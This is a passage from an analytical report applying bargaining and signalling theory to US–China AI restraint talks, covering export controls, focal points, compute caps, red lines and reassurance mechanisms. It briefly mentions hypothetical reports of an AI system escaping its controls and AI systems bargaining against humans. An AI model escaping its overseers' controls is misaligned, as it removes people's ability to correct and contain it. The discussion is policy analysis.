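| 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |

One side gains from lowering the other's fallback only if its own fallback falls by less. In the second row, A lowers B's fallback by 10 and gains 5 from the deal. In the third row, the same measure also lowers A's own fallback by 10, and A gains nothing. In the last row, it lowers A's fallback by 20, and A ends up worse off than before.

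Attitudes to risk also affect the division, and the side that is more afraid of losing a moderate deal gets a smaller share. If both fallbacks are 0 but B is cautious, with a payoff equal to the square root of its share, Nash's rule gives A about 67 of the 100.

### Offers, counter-offers and patience

Nash's rule leaves out the haggling, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled in 1982. In his model, A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each side values a deal less the later it comes. Its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now.

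Suppose both sides have the same discount factor δ and the proposer can get a share v. A side that refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth δv to it now. The proposer must therefore offer δv and can keep 1 − δv. This is the proposer's share, so v = 1 − δv, which gives v = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% and the other side accepts 47% at once. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches half each.

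If the two sides' discount factors differ, A's share as first proposer is (1 − δ<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − δ<sub>A</sub>δ<sub>B</sub>). A side's share rises with its patience, and with δ<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and δ<sub>B</sub> = 0.8, A gets about 71%. It is not obvious which government is more patient in AI negotiations. Elections give an American president reason to hurry, but a government that believes it is falling behind also has reason to hurry.

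*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected the two approaches. In one version of its model, delay makes an agreement worth less to both sides. In another, each refusal carries a risk that the talks break down. As the loss from delay or the risk of breakdown becomes very small, the result approaches the Nash solution. Negotiators could therefore come close to maximising Nash's product without ever having heard of it.

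This also helps to identify the right fallback, which is easy to get wrong. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes what the sides get while talks drag on, what they get if an outside event ends the talks, and what they get by walking out. A walkout option affects the division only if it is worth more than the share that the side that has it would get anyway. Take the fallbacks of 40 and 20 again, but suppose each side gets its fallback only by walking out, deadlock is worth 0 to both, and both are equally patient. The split is then 50–50 rather than 60–40, because neither side would want to leave.

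An AI race continues while diplomats talk, so each side's payoffs during deadlock probably matter most. A chip control already in force during the talks would then affect the terms more than a threat to impose one if they collapse, unless some outside event is likely to end the talks.

These results are for two players. With three fairly patient players who take turns proposing, any division can be an equilibrium. This limits how far the two-player results apply to a negotiation that may also involve the Netherlands, Taiwan and half a dozen companies.

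### What fairness can do

Negotiators also argue about what is fair. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) thinks that fairness norms evolved to help people choose among workable arrangements. As *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises his theory, a social arrangement must be stable to last, competition between groups favours the stable arrangements that are also efficient, and people use fairness norms to choose one of those that remain. On his account, people judge fairness by working out what they would agree to if they did not know which party they would be.

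On this view, fairness helps to balance power but cannot replace it. In the first example, an equal split gives A what it expects from conflict, so A is indifferent. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.7, the range starts at 0.6, and A will reject an equal split however fair it sounds. Within the range, an appeal to fairness could save a lot of haggling. But Binmore warns that our sense of fairness did not evolve for problems on the scale of a nation state, and an agreement between superpowers is larger still. Governments may need another way to settle on one deal, such as the focal points discussed in the next section.

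### Export controls as a bargaining move

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. In Nash's terms, the controls worsen China's fallback, because China would have less computing power in an unrestrained race. They should therefore improve the terms Washington can get, even if it imposed them for other reasons.

How much export controls on chips help depends on how well they can be enforced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect smuggling through third countries and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. They may also improve China's position if no deal is reached, because in the long run they push it to build its own chips. In the GPS-Bench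 simulation, the agent playing China's government wanted the controls to stay because they justified a drive for self-reliance.

Losses at home matter too, as the third and fourth rows of the table show. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the United States extended controls from chips to AI models. A letter required a licence for any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person in the world. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody, including Americans. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. A control like this could easily hurt the United States as much as it hurts China.

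The United States could also offer to lift a control in exchange for a concession, for example by allowing chip sales to China in return for a limit on training runs. But Bessent said in September that chip controls were not up for negotiation. While that position holds, the controls can weaken China's position if there is no deal, but the United States cannot trade them for concessions.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an explicit exchange through a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the most advanced chips.

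### Paying countries to join

Benefit sharing raises the value of the deal and leaves the fallback unchanged. Suppose an agreement is worth 15 to a country whose fallback is worth 20, so the country refuses. It would join if the members added benefits worth 10, and it would end up with 25. It would also join if they cut its fallback to 10 by withholding chips, but it would end up with only 15. Withholding chips seems to require less of the members, but it gives the country a lasting reason to find other suppliers.

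*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes benefit sharing mainly as a way to attract states that are not at the frontier of AI. It also reports a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that leading states might favour sharing because it could increase their share of the world market. If the shared benefit is chips, the recipient can keep using them after leaving the agreement, so the deal also improves its fallback. Access to AI services hosted in the provider's data centres is easier to withdraw, which makes it safer for the provider but less attractive to the recipient.

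Most of this applies bargaining theory to AI only by analogy. Formal applications of the Nash solution to restraint agreements between states appear to be rare, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either superpower's fallback. China's is especially hard to judge because, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messaging and successive revisions of its rules.

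*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies the Nash solution to bargains between humans and AI systems. As the AI's bargaining power grows, the result approaches the deal that is best for the AI among those humans would accept. But if several AIs compete for the partnership, each bids until winning is worth no more to it than losing. If a losing AI still gets 30% of the total that a partnership would produce, the bidding raises the humans' share to 70%. A developing country whose market both the United States and China want might benefit similarly, unless the two agree beforehand on how much to offer.

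## Focal points: how negotiators settle on one line among many

A bargaining range usually contains many possible deals. In the earlier example, it included every division that gave A between 0.5 and 0.75. Nash's rule selects one of these divisions, but only for negotiators who know each other's payoffs. In the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling starts from a situation in which each side would rather concede a little more than lose the deal, and suspects the same of the other. Either could therefore hold out for more at almost any point. A will stop conceding where it expects B to stop pressing, while B tries to guess what A expects.

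Thomas Schelling thought that talks with many possible outcomes end at a focal point, an option people converge on because each expects the others to see it as the obvious one. Roger Myerson explains that when a game has several equilibria, anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings that draws attention to one of them can lead everyone to expect it, which makes it rational for each player to act accordingly (Myerson (2009), *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*). But a focal point cannot create an equilibrium. Mutual restraint is not stable in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, so the players will not keep to a line that requires it, however obvious the line is.

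### Puzzles and battle lines

Schelling tried the idea on an informal sample of people, who had to match one another's answers without communicating.

| Task | Answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Name an amount of money | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000, and all but 3 named a power of ten |
| Meet in New York with no place or time arranged | Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon |
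| Claim a share of $100, with nothing for anyone if the claims exceed $100 | 36 of 40 claimed $50 |
| As one of two rival commanders, draw the line your troops will occupy | 28 followed the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines |
| Share a $25 tax between incomes of $100 and $150 | 12 of 16 chose $10 and $15 |

A good meeting place had to be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

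The tax puzzle shows how much depends on which facts people are given. Adding details about family size and spending habits led most people back to an equal split. Governments dividing up computing power could exploit this. Shares based on population would favour China, while shares based on existing data centres would favour the United States, so whoever chooses the statistics may settle much of the division before the talks begin.

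A proposal can also become focal because it is the only one made. In one puzzle, a mediator suggested splitting $16 of lost money so that the owner got $11 and the finder $5. The owner and finder then had to write down compatible claims, and all 15 respondents followed the suggestion.

Which option seems obvious depends on who is choosing. In a 2005 interview with *Region Focus*, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling recalled that many of the people who chose Grand Central were Yale students. American and Chinese officials share fewer habits than classmates do, so the same option may not seem obvious to both sides.

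Schelling used the same reasoning to explain why some wars stay limited. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies refrained from using poison gas against each other on the battlefield, largely without negotiating. They could have settled on gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, but unlike "no gas", each of those rules raises questions about where and how much. Likewise, the United States used no atomic weapons in Korea, where a tacit limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to establish. A country that sends only equipment can show that it means to send no troops, but once it has sent some, it cannot easily show where it will stop.

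He concluded that limits of this kind must be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". The same applies to concessions. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49% will seem to be still giving ground. He also warned that a limit becomes much weaker once someone crosses it. If one side used nuclear weapons in a small war, both would find it harder to rely on the old limit in the next one.

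Schelling's analysis can help identify the terms negotiators might agree on, but it is little help in estimating how likely they are to reach an agreement. He did not claim to know how often tacit limits succeed.

### When the two sides prefer different lines

His own results suggest that focal points work less well when players' interests conflict. In a second version of heads or tails, player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both chose heads, and the prizes were reversed if both chose tails. Heads was still the more popular choice, with 16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs choosing it. But if these players had been paired at random, they would have matched only about 58% of the time, compared with 75% in the version without a conflict and 50% for coin tosses. The Bs would have averaged $1.25, the same as if both players had tossed coins.

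Later experiments found that even a tiny conflict of interest can weaken a focal point. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), asked people to imagine that they and a stranger were each choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and a less famous building. When a match on either building paid both players $100, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two strangers would be expected to match 82% of the time. When a match paid one player $101 and the other $100, with each building favouring a different player, only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If that rate were the same in both roles, strangers would match about 52% of the time.

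*Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that in experiments by Crawford and colleagues, people playing some games with payoff differences of 2% matched less often than they would have by choosing randomly. This can happen because two players fail to match if both go for their own better prize or if both give way.

Perhaps real negotiators do better because they don't know exactly what each option is worth to the other side. Isoni and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players claimed discs on a grid and earned nothing if they claimed the same one. The obvious solution was for each player to take the disc nearer to them. This cue helped very little when players knew only their own payoffs. It helped more when neither knew the exact payoffs, but still less than when the players had no conflict.

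Higher stakes don't seem to solve the problem either. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that people matched on the obvious option more often as the stakes rose, but only when the payoffs were symmetric.

Equality is a more robust focal point. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Faillo and colleagues with three options, two of which paid one player 10 and the other 9. Most players (69%) chose the third option when it paid 9 to each, although this was less in total, but fewer than 6% chose it when it paid 9 and 8. In older experiments with offers and counter-offers, Alvin Roth and his colleagues also found that agreements tended towards equal expected earnings.

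Most of these experiments were single rounds without communication, so they count most heavily against tacit restraint, such as several companies each stopping at an unspoken level of capability. Diplomats can propose a line openly, so they won't choose different ones by accident. For them, a focal point instead helps end the haggling and gives each side a reason to believe that the other won't soon ask for more. An equal limit may do this best, but the same cap on training could require the country with more chips to give up much more.

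### Human control of nuclear weapons

A promising line is therefore simple enough to state in a sentence, visible to both sides, and discrete, so that crossing it is clearly different from approaching it. It must also be common knowledge, meaning that each side recognises the line, knows that the other does, and knows that the other knows this. For the line to restrain rivals, both must also be able to tell when someone has crossed it.

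The closest thing in AI to "no gas" is Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is simple and requires no number, and both presidents endorsed it publicly. Agreeing to it probably also required little sacrifice, as neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine.

But neither side could easily tell if the other had crossed this line, because governments keep their nuclear command systems secret. The statement also doesn't settle whether giving an officer two minutes to approve whatever an AI system recommends counts as control. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is even less distinct, because the two governments would have to agree on which military actions are major.

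### Limits on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, and California used the same number in its 2025 law on frontier AI, after Trump had revoked the order. Precedents and powers of ten can both serve as focal points of the kind Schelling described.

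Developers are free to cross these thresholds, but doing so triggers duties such as reporting and risk assessment. A foreign government would also have to rely largely on what the developers disclose. Two well-known numbers are less focal than one because negotiators may choose different numbers, just as people lost on a map with several houses may go to different houses.

A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup>. Developers would have to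 report runs above 10<sup>22</sup> in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

The simplest rule would be "no superintelligence", which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could use that rule as a line, because it could be too late by the time anyone was sure that a system had crossed it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so they use compute as a proxy. Under the draft, any unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

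They also defend numerical caps in general, arguing that numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of words. This is a fair reply to Schelling, whose argument for qualitative limits is strongest where nobody writes anything down. Once two governments have signed a treaty, both know the number from the text. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Still, the two countries had begun with a qualitative line, in the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

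Writing a number down doesn't make it a natural place to stop, though. A developer that wanted a cap of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> could point out that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and that between 50 and 100 models were already above the draft's cap by mid-2025. The draft also allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine. These exceptions may well be sensible, but they make the cap a rule like "some gas" rather than "no gas".

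Both sides would need a lot of help to tell that someone had broken the cap. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot count the operations inside it, so the draft relies on inspectors (the section on monitoring discusses how good such checks have to be). The draft also requires owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Breaches of that rule are easier to see, because an undeclared cluster is a violation whatever its owner uses it for.

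### Why a fixed number drifts

A compute threshold becomes a less accurate proxy for danger over time, because developers keep finding ways to train models to a given capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations today would take C/3<sup>t</sup> after t years.

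At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> in two years and less than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four, at which point nobody would have to report it. Meanwhile, a run at the legal limit would keep producing better models. After three years, 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> achieve now, which is above the European threshold.

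The true rate may have changed since 2024, and progress is uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Developers can also improve results by using more computation when a model answers questions, and a cap on training does not count that computation.

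The draft treaty deals with this by restricting research into better training methods, which would be far more intrusive than a cap alone. It also lets the head of a technical body change the thresholds immediately in urgent cases, but a change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

Every change to the cap reopens the question of where to set it. A cap that followed the estimate exactly would fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> after a year, and a government that disliked this figure could easily suggest another. Dividing the cap by ten roughly every two years would follow the same trend in round numbers. The cap would be a little loose by the end of each period, but the two governments could agree on the whole schedule at the start and would have less to argue about later.

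### The dispute over red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. It doesn't name any, but the campaign's website gives examples, including bans on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, on systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, and on the use of AI for mass surveillance.

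Critics object that almost none of these is a line in the usual sense of a clear threshold that triggers drastic action. Models get gradually better at tests of self-replication, and no particular score stands out. Governments already use AI for surveillance, and existing models arguably already give some help with weapons. One could use the same form to write a "red line" against AI that threatens jobs or uses too much water. On this view, the call's signatories may have had very different policies in mind, and will find out only when someone tries to write the rules.

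The campaign replies that the call was a first step and that choosing the lines comes next. It argues that if capabilities rise gradually and there is no natural threshold, governments should create one. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants already work with limits such as a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of catastrophe, and the system would still work if they had chosen a somewhat different number. A technical body could fill in the details and update them. The campaign also points to companies' own thresholds. For example, OpenAI has committed that if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

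Schelling's work supports part of this reply. A department store sign telling separated couples to meet at the information booth is arbitrary, and it works because everyone can see it. However, an aviation regulator has authority over airlines and access to their records, whereas rival governments would have to judge each other, and they cannot observe a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe or measure the pace of a company's research. The critics are therefore right about most of the examples as they stand, though lines of this kind are still possible.

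A shared test with an agreed threshold would come closer. Both governments could run the same evaluation of whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, and agree that success in half of the attempts crosses the line. That threshold would be arbitrary, but both governments would know what it was and could check any model they had access to. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected from the Shenzhen meeting would have been a step towards such a test.

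## Hidden information and credible signals

A shared test shows what one disclosed model can do, but it reveals little about models that a government keeps secret or how that government would behave if it got ahead. Both are private information, meaning something one side knows about its own capabilities, costs or intentions and the other does not. On Fearon's account, private information can prevent a deal only if the side that has it also has a reason to misrepresent it, because otherwise that side could tell the other.

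### The risky demand

Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of a stake worth 1. If B refuses, they enter a conflict, such as an unrestrained AI race, which A wins with probability 0.6. Conflict costs A 0.1 whether it wins or loses, so its expected payoff is 0.5. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.25, and only B knows which. A government with plenty of its own chips might have the low cost, and one that would have to smuggle chips in might have the high cost.

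A low-cost B expects 0.35 from conflict, so it accepts any demand up to 0.65. A high-cost B expects only 0.15 and accepts any demand up to 0.85.

| A demands | If B's cost is 0.05 | If B's cost is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B accepts, and A gets 0.65 | B accepts, and A gets 0.65 |
| 0.85 | B refuses, and A gets 0.5 | B accepts, and A gets 0.85 |

Let h be the probability that B has the high cost. Demanding 0.85 gives A an expected payoff of 0.85h + 0.5(1 − h), which is more than 0.65 when h is above about 43% (0.15/0.35). If h is 60%, A expects 0.71 from the larger demand and accepts a 40% chance of conflict. If conflict occurs, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.35, though a split of 0.6 and 0.4 would have been better for both.

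A is more careful when conflict would do it more harm. If that harm is 0.3 instead of 0.1, A makes the larger demand only if h is above about 64%. A government that fears an AI race should therefore ask for less, even if it knows no more about its rival.

Hidden information about strength can also prevent a deal. If A and B each think they have a 60% chance of winning, and their costs are 0.1 and 0.05, A wants at least 0.5 and B wants at least 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon points out that rational leaders should take such a disagreement as a sign that the other side knows something they don't. Yet he knew of no clear case in which leaders took an adversary's tough stance as evidence that their own side was less likely to win a war. He suggests that the limits of human reasoning may explain such disagreements better than military secrets do.

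### Why A cannot just ask

If A asked B about its costs and believed the answer, B would always claim that they were low, because A would then demand 0.65 rather than 0.85. A high-cost B would gain 0.2 from the lie, so A learns nothing from the answer. Fearon proves more generally that if B's announcement doesn't affect anyone's payoffs, and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A demands the same share whatever B says and the risk of war is unchanged.

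Game theorists call such costless statements cheap talk. It can help people who want the same thing, such as a separated couple choosing where to meet, but it is much less useful when one side gains from deceiving the other.

On 21 July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", because Russia had reason to sound determined whether or not it would fight.

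Sometimes a state hides its strength instead. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced this, and convincing proof could have helped Russia prepare.

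An AI company that wants investment may exaggerate how close it is to a breakthrough, while one that fears theft or regulation may play down its progress. A government may do either, depending on whether it wants to deter its rival or avoid alarming it. So Trump's talk of winning and Xi's warnings about losing control are poor guides to how much either leader would value a restraint agreement.

### When a signal separates honest parties from cheats

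A costly signal is an act that is informative because a side with different intentions would lose more than it gained by copying it. An act isn't informative just because it is costly. Suppose an honest developer gains 4 from being trusted, and a developer that is secretly racing gains 6 because trust would give it time to pull ahead. If making a pledge reduces each developer's payoff by 1, the honest one still gains 3 and the racing one gains 5. Both make the pledge, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

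Open inspection might reduce the honest developer's payoff by 1, through staff time and exposed trade secrets, but reduce the racer's by 7 because inspectors would find its hidden project. The honest developer would still gain 3 overall, while the racer would lose 1 and so refuses. In general, a signal separates honest parties from cheats when an honest party would lose less by sending it than it gains from being trusted, and a cheat would lose more.

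Raising the price of the pledge would not have worked, because deterring the racer would take a price above 6 and the honest developer would pay no more than 4.

Refusing inspection isn't always evidence of guilt, though. If inspection would expose so many secrets that it lowered the honest developer's payoff by 5, the honest developer would refuse too. Inspectors need enough access to catch cheats, but not so much that honest parties refuse, a problem discussed in the section on monitoring.

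A signal can also be useful even if it does not separate the types perfectly. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is honest, and that all honest developers and half of secret racers would accept inspection. If the developer accepts, the probability that it is honest rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. That could be enough for restraint in an assurance game, depending on how much confidence restraint requires.

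### Tying hands, sinking costs and two more mechanisms

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly. A leader can sink costs, which means bearing them immediately whatever happens later, or tie hands, which means creating a penalty that applies only if the leader fails to follow through. The usual penalty is an audience cost, which voters, investors or allies impose on a leader who goes back on a public statement.

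In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who has publicly promised to fight may gain concessions, but will find it harder to back down without them.

Many real signals both use up resources and change the sender's incentive to follow through. Mobilising an army costs money immediately, and it gives the state more reason to fight by making victory more likely. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) shows that bluffing becomes possible when a single act has both effects.

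Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more by separating when the sender pays from whether its later conduct affects the bill.

| | The cost is the same whatever the sender does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk cost: money spent on safety research | Reducible cost: a deposit that the sender recovers by keeping its promise |
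| The sender pays later | Instalment cost: yearly funding for an inspectorate | Tied hands: a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |

In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an instalment cost. His example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but recovers part of its value if the state goes to war. A sender that signals through instalments may stop paying, so a government that promises ten years of funding for inspectors may also need to tie its hands.

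In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal made a commitment more credible when they were expensive. When the cost was low, only signals with reducible costs did. This is encouraging for deposits and escrow, although people in an experiment may judge signals differently from an intelligence agency.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They treated Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its model Claude as an instalment cost, because the company gave up revenue it could have earned later.

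### Do audiences punish broken promises?

The evidence on audience costs is mixed. In Michael Tomz's survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that part of this penalty is for threatening force in the first place. That part would presumably not apply to a leader who promised restraint.

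Historical work gives less support to the theory of audience costs. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), found that leaders usually avoid threats that would clearly commit them, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether leaders' actions match their words. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs* (2012) and found little evidence that audience costs were decisive. But leaders who fear these costs may avoid empty threats, so historical cases could understate the effect.

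Most of this research concerns threats, while a restraint agreement depends on reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a survey experiment by Takei which suggests that audience costs can make assurances credible too. But it is doubtful that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they thought the United States had gained from it. Investors might be just as lenient with a company that abandoned a pause and released a profitable model.

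### Reassuring rivals about a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman warned that rivals might attack a state that seemed close to a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026) examines how the United States could reassure those rivals. Restraint here means that it would not threaten another country's survival, which the paper calls "trampling", even if AI made this easy. Such restraint doesn't require slowing AI development.

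In the paper's model, A may be restrained or aggressive, and B cannot tell which. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it to trample B. Suppose each side loses 10 if B attacks, B loses 100 if trampled, and an aggressive A would gain 50 from trampling B.

Sunk costs cannot reassure B. Like the secret racer, an aggressive A values trust more than a restrained A does. A restrained A would give up at most 10 to avoid the attack, while an aggressive A would give up as much as 60, because it would also get the chance to gain 50. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since A bears them whether or not it exploits B.

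Tied hands can work, but only if A faces a penalty of at least 50 for breaking its promise. Even an aggressive A would then keep it. B still wouldn't know A's intentions, but it wouldn't need to, because the penalty changes A's incentives.

The paper identifies two obstacles. One is the "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state once it has overwhelming power. Foreign governments would have little left to punish it with, and vast economic growth could make today's fortunes look small. The state would probably still care somewhat about its reputation, but according to the paper, this would probably not be enough.

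The "type shift" problem is that a restrained government may become aggressive or lose office to an aggressive one. If p is the probability of this, B expects to lose 100p by waiting and 10 by attacking, so it waits only if p is at most 10%. This assumes that the new government would break the promise, which it wouldn't do if the penalty already exceeded anything an aggressive government could gain. The danger is therefore a future government that values domination more than the penalty's designers expected.

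Reducible costs avoid some of the weaknesses of audience costs because they put assets at risk. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But it is hard to know how many chips to deposit, and a state powerful enough to overpower its rivals might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying them as soon as it detected an attack.

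A more ambitious approach is to make trampling impossible through what the paper calls "foreclosure guarantees", which could include AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. Developers cannot yet guarantee this behaviour, and rivals would have trouble checking it or ruling out secret models. Even a harmless-looking system might help scientists invent a weapon, or help engineers build a successor without those limits.

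"Active shields" are proposed weapons that would fire only after an enemy attack. Both sides would have a reason to fool the shields' sensors, so a simpler restriction on where a weapon can operate may be easier to trust. Another proposal would automatically lock or destroy American assets, such as military data centres, after an American first strike. The Iran nuclear deal is a loose precedent, since a complaint of serious non-compliance could bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to prevent it.

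Washington could start with more ordinary measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more authority over first strikes. The details would matter a lot, because an AI-enabled strike might fall outside the law. One earlier war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might involve no service members and end sooner. Rivals could also take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close, and be alarmed.

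None of these measures would be enough on its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that combining them is more promising if rivals are unsure what AI will make possible. Suppose B would attack if it thought the overall danger from A was above 10%. B thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40% chance that A would get it if so, and a 60% chance that A would then use it against B, which makes the overall danger 12%. Lowering only the 60% to below 50% would bring the total under 10%, so modest reassurance could prevent a war without removing all of B's doubts.

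### When openness makes a race safer

In a race, learning how close a rival is can make both sides more reckless, whereas better information mostly helped in the cases above. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each have a level of research capability and choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus s. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both.

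A safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a safe win by the rival 1 − η, where η measures enmity. The chance of winning depends on the gap in performance and on m, which measures how decisive that gap is. With a gap of 0.2, the stronger state wins about 55% of the time if m is 1 and about 98% if m is 20.

The danger of openness is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. To win, the weaker state will cut its safety level to as little as 1 − η times the leader's, so the leader must cut its own safety far enough to stay ahead even then. If the leader's lead in capability is L, its safety level is L/η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, so disaster is 90% likely. A lead of 0.45 reduces this to 50%, and a lead of 0.9 allows full safety.

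Public knowledge of capabilities therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. If each state knows only its own capability, neither can tell whether the race is close, and a weak state may keep cutting corners on safety in the hope that its rival is weaker still. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, and states that know they are far apart in capability become much more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck matters little.

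They also find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety choices matter more relative to the winner's. Each state then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and has an incentive to rely on the other's precautions.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, as the first nuclear race showed. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but uncertainty about Germany's progress was one reason to continue. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

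It isn't clear how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology iterates on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search through many unproven ideas. If progress comes mainly from larger versions of known systems, a lead of a few months might matter a lot, and publicising a narrow gap could be harmful. If progress depends on unpredictable discoveries, openness looks better.

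The two governments could also share some kinds of information and not others. For example, a report on how an AI system escaped its controls need not disclose how far ahead its developer is. But the game-theoretic model leaves out the possibility of negotiating a limit, and enforcing a limit usually requires some knowledge of capabilities. The governments may therefore have to share information about capabilities to end the race, even if sharing it is risky while the race is unrestrained.

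### What the 2026 pauses signalled

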